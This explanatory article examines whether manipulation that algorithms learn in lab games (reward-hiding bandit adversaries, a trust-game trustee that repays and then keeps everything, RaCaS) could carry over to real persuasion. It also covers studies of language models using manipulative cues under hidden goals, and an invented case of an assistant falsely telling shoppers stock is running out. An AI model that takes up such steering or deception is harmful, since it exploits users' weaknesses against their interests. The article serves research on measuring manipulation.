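# Could manipulation learned in simple tasks carry over to real-world persuasion?

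## What would it mean for manipulation learned in a game to generalise?

Computer programs can learn by trial and error to steer people's choices in simple games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such programs for three games: choosing between two squares on a screen, pressing a key for some symbols and holding back for others, and investing money with a partner. In each game, the volunteers' behaviour shifted towards a goal the researchers had set beforehand.

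It was unclear from the start how much this tells us about life outside the games. The paper presents its method as applicable "in principle" to any decision-making task. In a CSIRO news release (2021), Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering". Six days later Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, wrote in *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour* (2021) that the findings "involved limited and unrealistic situations" and that putting the approach into action would take more research.

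A player in the two-square game looked at smiley and sad faces and earned a cent for each smiley face. Someone deciding on a loan or a vote talks with other people, has something to lose, hears rival opinions and can walk away. Manipulation could generalise from the game to such decisions in three different ways, because the program's trained behaviour, the procedure that produced it and the human weakness it relied on could each carry over without the others.

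### Learning to steer

These programs learn through reinforcement learning. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action and collects a reward, a number that its designers attach to the outcomes they want. Over many thousands of steps, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, the rule the program uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

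Dezfouli and colleagues called their program the adversary. In the two-square game, its state summarised the player's choices and winnings so far, its action was to decide which squares would pay on the next turn, and it received a reward each time the player picked the square the researchers had chosen in advance. Training it on live people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained it on a learner model, a neural network fitted to the recorded choices of earlier players. They tested it on people only after training was over. "Adversary" describes the program's role and doesn't imply harm, since one version in the investment game was rewarded for leaving both partners with equal sums.

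Such a score counts choices, mistakes or money. It doesn't measure deceit or weakness, so whether the resulting influence should be called "manipulation" has to be judged separately.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion, the broader and neutral term, means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments for the listener to scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as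 contentious because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals, and each fits some ordinary case poorly. If manipulation must bypass reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then a guilt trip does not qualify, because its target still deliberates. A definition that covers any non-rational influence is far too broad, since it includes even dressing up for a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. That covers misdirection and many uses of cognitive bias, but not a teenager openly nagging for a phone. Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator gets the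 target to adopt a false belief, or an emotion that the situation does not warrant. This account fits Iago well but leaves out plain peer pressure.

The definition above, deception or exploiting weakness, is closest to one Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It covers more ordinary cases than either half would alone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, joining two conditions with an "or" doesn't explain what they have in common.

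Recent writing on AI often adds a hidden incentive to the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, combine hidden incentives with the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and allow that a hidden incentive may be good for the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the competing definitions by four properties: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts as if planning to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful. They warn that an incentive alone is not manipulation, since a system with too little data or training may never act on it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness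 as a useful proxy for manipulation but cites guilt trips as a reason not to rely on it entirely. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers the view that the real manipulators are the people who design an algorithm.

Even in the 2020 games, what counts as manipulation depends on the definition. In the two-square game, the program secretly chose where to place the payoffs but never misreported one. In the key-pressing game, it reordered the symbols so that people would make more mistakes, which exploits limited attention without telling anyone anything false. The equal-shares version of the investment game also steered people, but towards an outcome that few would call harmful. That version would count as manipulation under a definition that requires only hidden influence, but not under one that requires harm.

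### What a changed choice can show

Suppose a shopper switches from one laptop to another after chatting with an assistant. The assistant may have truthfully pointed out that the second laptop has the better battery, or it may have invented a sale that ends tonight. The purchase record looks the same either way. With a control group for comparison, such records can be used to measure efficacy, or how much an attempt at influence changes people's beliefs or actions. Establishing manipulation also requires evidence of how the assistant influenced them.

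Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the conversations that changed people's minds could contain both honest arguments and manipulative cues. They separately measured propensity, which is how often a system attempts manipulation, whether or not it works. On questions of public policy, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers had told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had only given it a hidden goal. Despite this gap, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants in that domain.

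Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in 1,035 conversations about everyday problems such as loneliness and investing. The results of prompts that earlier researchers had designed to detect manipulative tactics did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects, and vice versa.

### Transfer and external validity

The source task is the simple task in which a system learned something, and the target setting is the realistic one in which researchers test it. Transfer is a change in performance or behaviour in the target setting that training on the source task causes. If a chatbot trains on a game and later sells a lot of insurance, the sales alone don't show transfer, because it might have sold as much without the game. Researchers have to compare it with an otherwise identical chatbot that never had the training.

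A finding has external validity if it holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those in the study. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes for participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States and Britain in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, and that none of the three domains they tested (finance, health and public policy) was highly predictive of the others.

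A finding can hold in many settings even if no system transfers what it learned from one setting to another. If companies trained a new adversary for every shop and clinic, and each one steered people successfully, the 2020 result would have high external validity, even though each adversary had learned to steer people only in the setting where it was used.

### Five things that could carry over

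Most literally, the trained policy itself could carry over, as when a salesman recites his old script word for word in a new town. Evidence for this would be a system that, with no training after the game, influences people in the new setting more than an untrained copy does. The obstacle for the 2020 programs is their limited output. The adversary in the two-square game could only reward the left square, the right, both or neither, so it could not produce a sentence. Even within that game, an adversary trained against one kind of simulated learner did much worse against another.

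Reusing the method is different from reusing a trained adversary. It means collecting fresh choices in the new setting, fitting a new learner model to them and training a new adversary against that model. The method has generalised if people then move towards the target more than they do under a neutral arrangement. Dezfouli and colleagues claim in their 2020 paper that their framework could apply to any task in this sense. The three games lend the claim some support, because the team trained afresh for each one. The team did not test whether an adversary from one game would work in another.

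Perhaps only the human weakness carries over. A person who bids too much at auctions for fear of missing out may also rush to book a hotel when the website says that two rooms are left, even with no AI involved. Researchers could test this by measuring the same people in the game and in a real decision. Those who are easiest to steer in the game should also be the easiest to steer in the real decision by the same means. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that their adversaries exploit something like a distilled form of the familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the relation between what the adversaries exploit and those biases to future research.

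Language models, the systems behind chatbots, work with words, so the same model can play a game and talk to a customer. Skill at influence learned in the game could therefore carry over to the conversation. Evidence for this would be that a model with practice on simple influence tasks changes people's beliefs or actions more, relative to a control group, than the same model without the practice. Showing that the model is persuasive would not be enough, because it could have learned to persuade elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative as well as persuasive behaviour from it.

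Finally, the disposition to manipulate could generalise, making a model more likely to try manipulation in other settings. A child who finds that fibbing about homework works may start to fib about other things, well or badly. To test for this, researchers would train a model on a simple task that rewards manipulation, then compare how often it attempts manipulation unprompted in unrelated work before and after the training.

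Weaker evidence comes from testing whether the same models manipulate most in every task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six language models by their rate of manipulation in each of five tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relation. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales task. This is evidence against manipulativeness being a general trait that some models have more of than others. However, with six models each correlation is imprecise, and a ranking cannot show what training does. Practice on one task might make every model more manipulative on all the others without making the rankings any more consistent across tasks.

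### An invented case: from two buttons to a shop

A company might train a system on a game with two buttons, A and B. The system decides when each button pays a coin, and it earns a reward whenever a player presses A. Players tend to stay with a button that has just paid, so the system learns to make A pay early and to schedule B's coins for turns when the player is unlikely to press B. The company then installs the system in a shopping assistant, hoping to sell the more expensive of two pairs of headphones.

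The system cannot write, so the engineers let it hand out discount coupons whenever it would have paid coins. Shoppers take the coupons, check the price on another site and buy what they had already meant to buy. Coupons handed out at random work just as well, so the policy has not transferred.

The engineers start again. They record thousands of shopping sessions, fit a model to them and train a new system against the model. This one does sell more of the more expensive headphones than a control version, so the method has generalised. They find that it works by showing people such a long list of products that tired shoppers take whatever is at the top. That is a different weakness from the one in the game, and the players who were easiest to steer with coins are no easier to steer in the shop.

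Meanwhile, a colleague writes out the button game as text and uses it to train the language model that writes the assistant's replies. Afterwards, the model more often tells shoppers that stock is running out when it is not. Few of them believe it, and it sells no more headphones than the original model did. It has become more disposed to manipulate but no more skilled at it. The company's sales are up, but the new customers came from the retrained system, not the button game.

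## How have algorithms learned to steer people's choices in laboratory games?

The engineers in the invented case built their second, more successful system using the procedure that Dezfouli and colleagues had used in 2020. The 2020 programs controlled only which squares gave a reward, the order of some symbols, or the size of a repayment. Some entrants in an academic competition that used one of the same games wrote their rules by hand, so we can compare those rules with the trained programs to ask how much training helped.

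### From recorded play to a trained adversary

The researchers first fit the learner model, a recurrent neural network, to records of people playing without an adversary. The network keeps a short list of numbers as its memory of earlier turns. After each turn, it updates this list using the player's latest choice, the reward and whatever appeared on the screen. It then uses the list to calculate how likely the player is to choose each option next.

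Fitting the network means adjusting its internal weights until it gives high probabilities to the choices that people really made. Formally, the researchers minimise

L = −Σ log π(a),

where a is the choice a player made on some turn, π(a) is the probability the network had given to that choice, and the sum runs over every turn of every player. A choice that the network had rated at 90% adds about 0.1 to the total, while one it had rated at 10% adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

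These learner models are very small. Dezfouli and colleagues list ten memory cells for the two-square game, eight for the key-pressing game and three for the investment game in their supplement. They kept the networks small to limit prediction errors on sequences that an adversary may produce but that never occurred in ordinary play.

Next, the researchers freeze the learner model's weights, and the adversary plays the game against it repeatedly. In the two-square game, the adversary earns a reward whenever the learner model picks the target square.

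Over the 100 turns of the game, the adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. This rules out what would otherwise be the best policy, which is to always reward the target square and never the other one. The adversary can therefore only use the timing of rewards to maximise the number of turns on which the player picks the target. The software enforces the rule. Once a square has had its 25 rewards it gets no more, and if it is still owed ten with ten turns left, it gets one on each of those turns.

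This kind of training is sensitive to settings such as how fast the program learns and how often it tries a random move. For the two-square game, the team tried 18 combinations of these settings. They tested each resulting adversary in 2,000 simulated games at several points in its training and kept the one that steered the learner model most.

The adversary then plays against new people. In these games, the frozen learner model updates its memory after each choice the person makes but no longer makes choices itself. The adversary uses that memory to decide which squares will give a reward next. Dezfouli and colleagues call this a closed-loop adversary because the player's behaviour affects its next move. They also trained an open-loop adversary against a learner model, but its only inputs are how far the game has run and how much of the budget it has used, so it treats all players alike.

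### Rewards that nobody sees

Researchers call the two-square game a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly between the squares and learns only whether the chosen one gave a reward, not whether the other would have. The player therefore never sees a reward assigned to the unchosen square, although it still counts towards the adversary's budget.

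The table below shows an invented run of eight turns in which the left square is the target.

| Turn | Left pays? | Right pays? | Player picks | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | left | smiley face |
| 2 | yes | no | left | smiley face |
| 3 | yes | no | left | smiley face |
| 4 | no | yes | left | sad face |
| 5 | no | yes | left | sad face |
| 6 | yes | no | left | smiley face |
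| 7 | no | no | right | sad face |
| 8 | yes | yes | left | smiley face |

The adversary has now used five of the left square's rewards and three of the right square's. The player has seen all five on the left but none on the right. The left square gave a reward on five of seven tries and the right square failed on its only try, so staying with the left seems sensible to the player.

Each move in the table matches a tactic that Dezfouli and colleagues observed when they ran their adversary against the learner model. The adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary "burned" rewards by assigning them to the other square, where the player would not see them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later while the player mostly kept choosing the target. If the player strayed, the adversary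 briefly rewarded the target more often to bring the player back. One simulated player tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other square and getting no reward, and the adversary also burned rewards during those predictable returns.

The team tested the trained adversary on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. On average, these people picked the target on 70% of turns. Someone indifferent between the squares would pick it on 50%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). The researchers compared the result with this theoretical 50%, not with a group of players on a random schedule. Since the budget is the same on both sides, 50% is a reasonable benchmark if people have no preference for the left or right of a screen.

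Participants received $0.40 for taking part, plus one cent for each smiley face. Someone who clicked without thinking would collect about 25 cents in smiley faces on average, so playing well made little difference to their earnings. People had little reason to think hard about the pattern, keep notes or become suspicious.

### An order of symbols that produces mistakes

The key-pressing game, which psychologists call a go/no-go task, tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a "go" symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a "no-go" symbol, such as a blue triangle. Each participant saw 350 symbols, 90% of them "go" and 10% "no-go". The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not the number of each type, and it was rewarded when a participant made either kind of mistake.

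The team fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order, trained an open-loop adversary on that model, and tested it on 139 new people. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. That is about 23% more errors, but the error rate across all 350 symbols rose only from 2.7% to 3.3%. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the increase may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task.

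The adversary learned to exploit fatigue, or something like it. In the random-order data, people made more mistakes on no-go symbols late in the game, and the adversary placed more of these symbols towards the end. It still placed some throughout the task. Putting them all at the end would have worked less well, because people would have had to stay alert for only a short stretch.

Two details of the study's design affect how much we can conclude from the 2.2 extra errors. The researchers excluded everyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. This removes people who were hardly trying, but it also removes anyone the adversary caused to make that many, so the true effect could be larger than reported. The team also seems to have collected the random-order data first and the adversarial data afterwards, without randomly assigning people to the two groups, so some of the gap could come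 from differences between the workers in each group.

### A partner who repays, then stops

In the investment game, known as the multi-round trust task, the human is the investor and the adversary is the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and may send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

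The researchers first had 232 people play as investors against a trustee that repaid at random. The investors mostly sent more after a round in which they got a larger share back. Repaying more therefore helps a trustee attract investment, but it also reduces the trustee's profit from that investment.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on the same learner model. One of them, MAX, played the trustee and was rewarded each round with the amount it kept, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. In a test on 209 people, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than the random trustee did.

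The other, FAIR, received no reward until the final round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. It could not simply split the money evenly each time, because a small investment leaves the trustee with less than the investor. An investor who sends 10 units keeps 10 and the trustee holds 30, so returning a third leaves both with 20. But an investor who sends only 4 keeps 16, and the trustee has 12 at most, so no repayment can make them equal. FAIR had to raise investment before it could share the proceeds, and it too made high early repayments to build trust. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either MAX or random repayment did.

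Each unit was worth one cent to the human player, on top of the same $0.40. An investor who never sent anything would earn $2.00 over the ten rounds, and one who sent everything to a trustee that returned everything would earn $6.00. These sums are small, but they are several times what a player could make in the two-square game, and here people could see exactly what their partner had done after every round. They could also protect themselves completely by keeping their money, which was the closest option in any of the three games to refusing to play.

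### A rule written by hand

Dezfouli and colleagues took their bandit task from a project at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, along with the records of 484 people that they used to fit the task's learner model. To compare two styles of influence, *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had announced a contest to see who could bias people's choices most in this game. "Choice architecture" relies on psychological rules of thumb, such as the idea that first impressions last. "Choice engineering" uses a quantitative model of how people choose and searches for the rewards that would sway the model most.

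Entrants to the Choice Engineering Competition had the same budget of 25 rewards per side over 100 turns. In the static track, they fixed the whole reward sequence in advance, and every player got the same one. The rules allowed about 6 × 10⁴⁶ sequences, far too many to test on people, so a model should help in choosing one. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that chose each turn's rewards based on the player's choices so far.

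To show what engineering might achieve, Dan and Loewenstein simulated players using Q-learning, a standard model that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and favours the option with the higher estimate. A simple rule of thumb, which placed all the target's rewards first and all the other side's last, got these players to choose the target 55% of the time. The best static schedule they found using the model reached 64%. A year before the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues, they also trained a neural network to allocate rewards dynamically, and it reached 70%. All these figures come from simulations rather than people, and the schedules were tested on the same kind of player they were designed for.

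The entry that did best with real people was a set of instructions with no trained network. Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students, wrote it and called it RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". The idea came to them while colleagues were trying out their static schedules. In *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the project, the team recall that testers kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team concluded that people might like feeling that they had understood a pattern, even one that brought them nothing extra.

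RaCaS, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), therefore gives the target side a pattern to discover. Every second click on the target is rewarded during the first 11 turns, then every third until turn 25, every fourth until turn 40 and every fifth until turn 60, after which the intervals shorten again. If the player tries the other side, the pattern pauses until the player returns. Ten unrewarded clicks in a row trigger an easier version. The rules also require rewards on the other side. These mostly fall on turns when the target is also due for a reward and a player who has spotted the pattern is almost certain to click the target. Any that remain come at the end.

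The organisers tested all the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom faced one entry. The 262 who faced RaCaS picked the target on 69.8% of turns. Two slightly different versions of the rule scored 70.4% and 69.2%, a small replication within the contest.

Players lost a little by being steered. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6. At a cent per reward, the difference is 3.4 cents. As a group, the RaCaS players did no better than they would have by clicking at random. Some of the loss came in the final turns, when leftover rewards were concentrated on the neglected side, where only players still willing to try it found them.

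The size of the effect is more certain than the explanation that people were drawn to the pattern. Like the trained adversary, RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards, so players earned more per click on the target side. Someone who ignored patterns and only tracked which side had rewarded them more would have leaned the same way. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that this kind of reward learning cannot explain all of their results, but they did not ask players what they had noticed, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control or from direct reinforcement.

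### Who won the competition?

The organisers seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the contest. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein concluded that choice engineering was the most successful way of shaping behaviour in their task. According to a Hebrew University press release, *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines averaging over past outcomes, following trends, sticking with the last choice, and exploring. The university says this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. The release does not mention RaCaS.

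The two tracks probably explain the disagreement. In their 2019 announcement, Dan and Loewenstein said they would judge static and dynamic entries in separate contests. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a preprint that the organisers released in 2023 as an account of the static track, and the 2025 article very likely has the same scope. If so, the CATIE-based schedule was the best of those fixed in advance, and RaCaS, from the dynamic track, was the best entry overall. The list of authors also fits this reading, since Dan and Loewenstein had offered the winners coauthorship of the summary paper, and Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, is one of its three authors.

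Both versions of RaCaS beat the leading static schedule, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 points for one and 2 to 7 for the other. This puts the static winner at roughly 65%. If the organisers' conclusion rests on the static track, it is worded too broadly, because RaCaS, a rule built on a psychological hunch, did better in the same task with players from the same pool. Unlike the static entries, though, RaCaS could react to each player.

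Even among the static schedules, the model's advantage looks slim. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem also entered two static schedules that they had designed by intuition. They placed the target's rewards early and the other side's rewards just after a reward on the target, when people are unlikely to switch. The better one reached about 64%, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that it did not differ significantly from the static winner. The CATIE-based schedule may well have beaten the intuitive entries as a group, as the university's wording suggests, but it did not clearly beat the best of them.

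### Looking inside the learner model

More recently, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how such reward schedules affect people's habits of choice. In *Attractor Inversion*, they used recurrent networks with only four memory cells, which they call TinyRNNs. Networks this small are easier to study as a whole because one can map where their predictions go from any starting point.

The researchers looked for fixed points, the values where a prediction settles if the same thing keeps happening. In the bandit task, the fixed point for a player who keeps choosing one square without reward moved from −0.24 under ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. If those numbers are the log-odds of choosing the same square again, the probabilities are about 44% and 75%. Ordinary players would then drift away from a square that has stopped giving rewards, while players under the adversary would stay with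 it. This fits the adversary's tactic of rewarding the target choice only occasionally.

George and colleagues also claim that the method can identify vulnerable people in advance. They report a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline and their susceptibility, and classify 36% of people as resistant. They have not yet given enough support for this claim. The website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists their abstract without indicating whether it is for the main conference or a workshop, and they do not name the dataset in the abstract. The two tasks match those used in 2020, so they probably reused that data. But in the 2020 bandit experiment, nobody both played normally and faced the adversary, so it is not obvious where an individual's baseline would come from.

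The reported slope between baseline and susceptibility is −0.86. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, the slope would be −1 even if people's scores before and during the manipulation were unrelated, because the baseline is part of both quantities. A slope this close to −1 may therefore be weak evidence about who is easy to steer.

### Steering a partner in a cooperative game

Dezfouli and colleagues mentioned that a program could instead learn directly from a fixed set of recordings, with no learner model to practise on. This approach is now usually called offline reinforcement learning. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applied it to a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which both players want the same thing. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions or tomatoes into a pot, and then plate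 and deliver the soup.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained their program on 25 recorded games between pairs of people. They then changed the scoring, for instance by doubling the value of a soup if the human partner delivered it. People playing by the usual rules had no reason to take on the delivery. The program learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk off to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

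No pair in the recordings had done this, but some people had put plates on counters, and others had picked up plates that were close by. Offline reinforcement learning can combine these behaviors. It assigns a high value to states from which a soup gets delivered, then passes that value back to the earlier states that lead to them, so the program learns to put a plate within its partner's reach. Across the layouts tested, the program scored higher than others that copied human play or had trained in simulation.

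In a second experiment, tomato soup was worth double, and the program could block its partner's way to the onions. This version also estimated the partner's current goal, so it could stop blocking once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

The program could have earned high scores by cooking well, without influencing its partner. To check, Hong and colleagues paired it with a scripted partner that always went for onions and could not respond to influence. With this partner, it did about as well as the other methods, so its advantage with people must have depended on how they reacted. The researchers also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because people improve with practice whoever their partner is.

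Only ten people took part in the evaluation, and the same ten played with every method. The paper describes *Overcooked* as much simpler than real applications and leaves testing the findings in dialogue to future work. The influence is also hard to call manipulation, since putting a plate on the counter deceives nobody and blocking a path is done in plain view. Still, the study shows that a program can learn a way of influencing people that nobody demonstrated to it.

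The recordings came from games with different scoring, so the researchers rescored them by the new rules and trained the program on the result. They reused data across tasks but did not test whether a policy that had learned to influence people in one task could do so in another.

### What did training add to a good rule of thumb?

Only the two-square game allows a direct look at this question, and there the trained adversary has no visible advantage over the hand-written rule (70% against 69.8%). The figures come from separate projects with separate samples, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to one or the other. The spread in the RaCaS results implies a margin of about two points either way on its 69.8%, and the 2020 sample was smaller. A real difference of three points in either direction would fit the data, but a difference of ten would not unless the two groups of workers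 were very different.

A rule's ability to react to the player seems to matter more than where the rule came from. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five points, and in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, switching from a static to a dynamic schedule added six. The evidence for people is suggestive at best, because RaCaS differed from the static schedules in its regular pattern as well as in its ability to react.

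Nobody has compared the trained adversaries with hand-written strategies in the other two games. The go/no-go adversary beat a random order, but an experimenter could easily have written its rule by hand, which was to save some of the no-go symbols for the end, when people are tired. MAX beat a trustee that repaid at random and one whose goal was fairness, but neither had profit as its goal. MAX's tactic of repaying well at first and keeping everything in the last round is an old confidence trick. If hand-written versions of these tactics did as well as the trained ones, the 2020 results would still show that people can be steered, but not that learning made the steering stronger.

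Training helps mostly by reducing what designers need to know. Dezfouli and colleagues used one procedure for three games, and for two opposite goals in the trust game, without writing any of the tactics themselves. Against simulated Q-learners, the procedure reached 73.4% even though the adversary was not given the information that its opponent used Q-learning. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem, by contrast, needed an insight into how people feel about patterns, which has no obvious use for arranging no-go symbols or repaying an investor.

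The procedure needed recordings of hundreds of people for each game. In a game as simple as the two squares, a couple of students with a good idea could match it. Its advantage should be greatest where nobody yet has a good idea for steering people but many people have already left a record of their choices, as on any large shopping site.

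## Can a model of human choice built in one task be used in another?

The adversary from the two-square game would not work in a shop or a conversation, or even in the other two games in the same paper. Its only outputs are the four ways of assigning rewards to two squares, and its inputs, such as the number of rewards each square has had, are also specific to that game.

The method could be used in a new setting, but it needs a learner model that predicts people correctly there. A company without records from that setting could not fit its own model, so it would have to use one from elsewhere that is still accurate in the new setting.

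### The same game with another player

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried their procedure on games played by 1,000 simulated Q-learners. This gave them an adversary for Q-learners in the same game as their adversary for people. They tested the one built for Q-learners on people, and the one built for people on Q-learners.

| Adversary trained on a model of | Tested on | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
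| Q-learners | the same model | 73.8% |
| Q-learners | actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | the model of people | 58.1% |
| people | the same model | 76.4% |
| people | actual people | 70% |
| people | the model of Q-learners | 55.2% |

Against each model, the adversary trained on the other model raised choices of the target above 50% by less than a third as much as the adversary trained on that model. The two adversaries had learned different tactics. A few rewards on the target kept a Q-learner's probability of choosing it at 70 to 80% through the first half of the game, as long as the other square gave no rewards, so the adversary for Q-learners saved the other square's rewards until late. The adversary for people began assigning those rewards earlier, once the player had settled on the target and was unlikely to find them.

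The supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that both swapped tests used learner models, so no person in the study faced the adversary built for Q-learners. The swap also changed the player rather than the task, and an algorithm probably differs from a person more than two groups of people differ from each other. Still, most of the effect disappeared even though the rules and the budget of rewards stayed the same.

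### Why success in simulation shrinks

The adversary trained for people was also less effective against real players. Its bias fell from 76.4% against the learner model to 70% against people, losing about a quarter of its lead over 50%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that these players may have differed from the people whose choices trained the learner model. With Q-learning, the same algorithm supplied both the training data and the test, and the bias fell by only 0.4 points, so the procedure can carry over almost intact when the learner model is accurate. With people, either the new players were different or the model predicted them badly, and the experiment cannot show which.

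A learner model can predict poorly even if the players are the same, because it learns from situations that occur in ordinary play and the adversary then creates different ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes between training and use while the way people respond to any given input stays the same. Suppose hardly anyone in the training data had collected eight rewards in a row from the left square and then gone ten turns without one. The learner model will still output a probability for the next choice of a player with this history, but it is extrapolating from people with different histories.

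Training makes the learner model's errors a bigger problem than they would be by chance. The adversary gets the same reward whether it exploits a real human weakness or finds a history in which the model wrongly predicts that a person will keep choosing the target. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it will tend to find histories that produce these errors.

As a remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues keep their networks small and propose a loop. Researchers would test the adversary on people, add those people's choices to the data, refit the learner model and train the adversary again. They conjecture that this "will often converge". But each round needs new volunteers from the setting being modeled, so the loop helps where researchers can collect data and does little for someone hoping to avoid collecting more. A new task also changes the options, instructions and stakes, as well as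 the histories.

### Does a fast learner stay a fast learner?

A model would be easier to move between tasks if people had stable learning habits that a researcher could measure once and use anywhere. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested for such habits in 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each played three learning games in one session.

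In one game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In another, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the better box switched sides without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. They had to remember up to five pictures at once, and the feedback was always accurate.

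The researchers fitted reinforcement learning models, similar to Q-learning, to each person's choices. In these models, each outcome r updates the estimate V of an option's worth:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. For good outcomes, the same people had an average α of 0.77 in the box game and 0.07 in the button game. One reward therefore moves an estimate from 0 to 0.77 in the box game, but only to 0.07 in the button game. The average in the butterfly game was 0.22. Part of this gap probably comes from the models, since the one for the button game has a separate working-memory component that can account for fast learning. But the parameters differed more between games than between people within a game.

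Differences between people were a little more consistent across games. After allowing for age, someone whose choices were one standard deviation noisier than average in the butterfly game was about 0.28 standard deviations noisier than average in the box game. Learning rates for good outcomes were also weakly correlated between the butterfly game and each of the others. Neither measure was correlated between the box game and the button game, which had the least in common. People with higher learning rates for bad outcomes in one of those two games tended to have lower ones in the other, though this relation fell just short of statistical significance.

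Noisy measurement could have produced such weak agreement, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who had the same parameters in every game and analysed them in the same way as the real players. This analysis detected the agreement every time, and the correlations among real people were significantly lower than those among simulated players in most comparisons.

An adversary that relied on a person's learning rate in the box game would therefore misjudge the same person in the button task. But the differences between tasks made sense, since people updated fastest where the better box kept moving. A model that had learned how people adjust to many different tasks might predict how they would adjust to a new one.

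### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to build a model of human choice that works across tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including each participant's instructions, choices and feedback, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the choices. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The experiments include many bandit tasks.

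The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored Centaur by its average log loss per choice, the same kind of loss used to train the 2020 learner models. Centaur's loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for established cognitive models of the individual tasks. This means Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64% on average, while the cognitive models gave it about 57% (both geometric averages). Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

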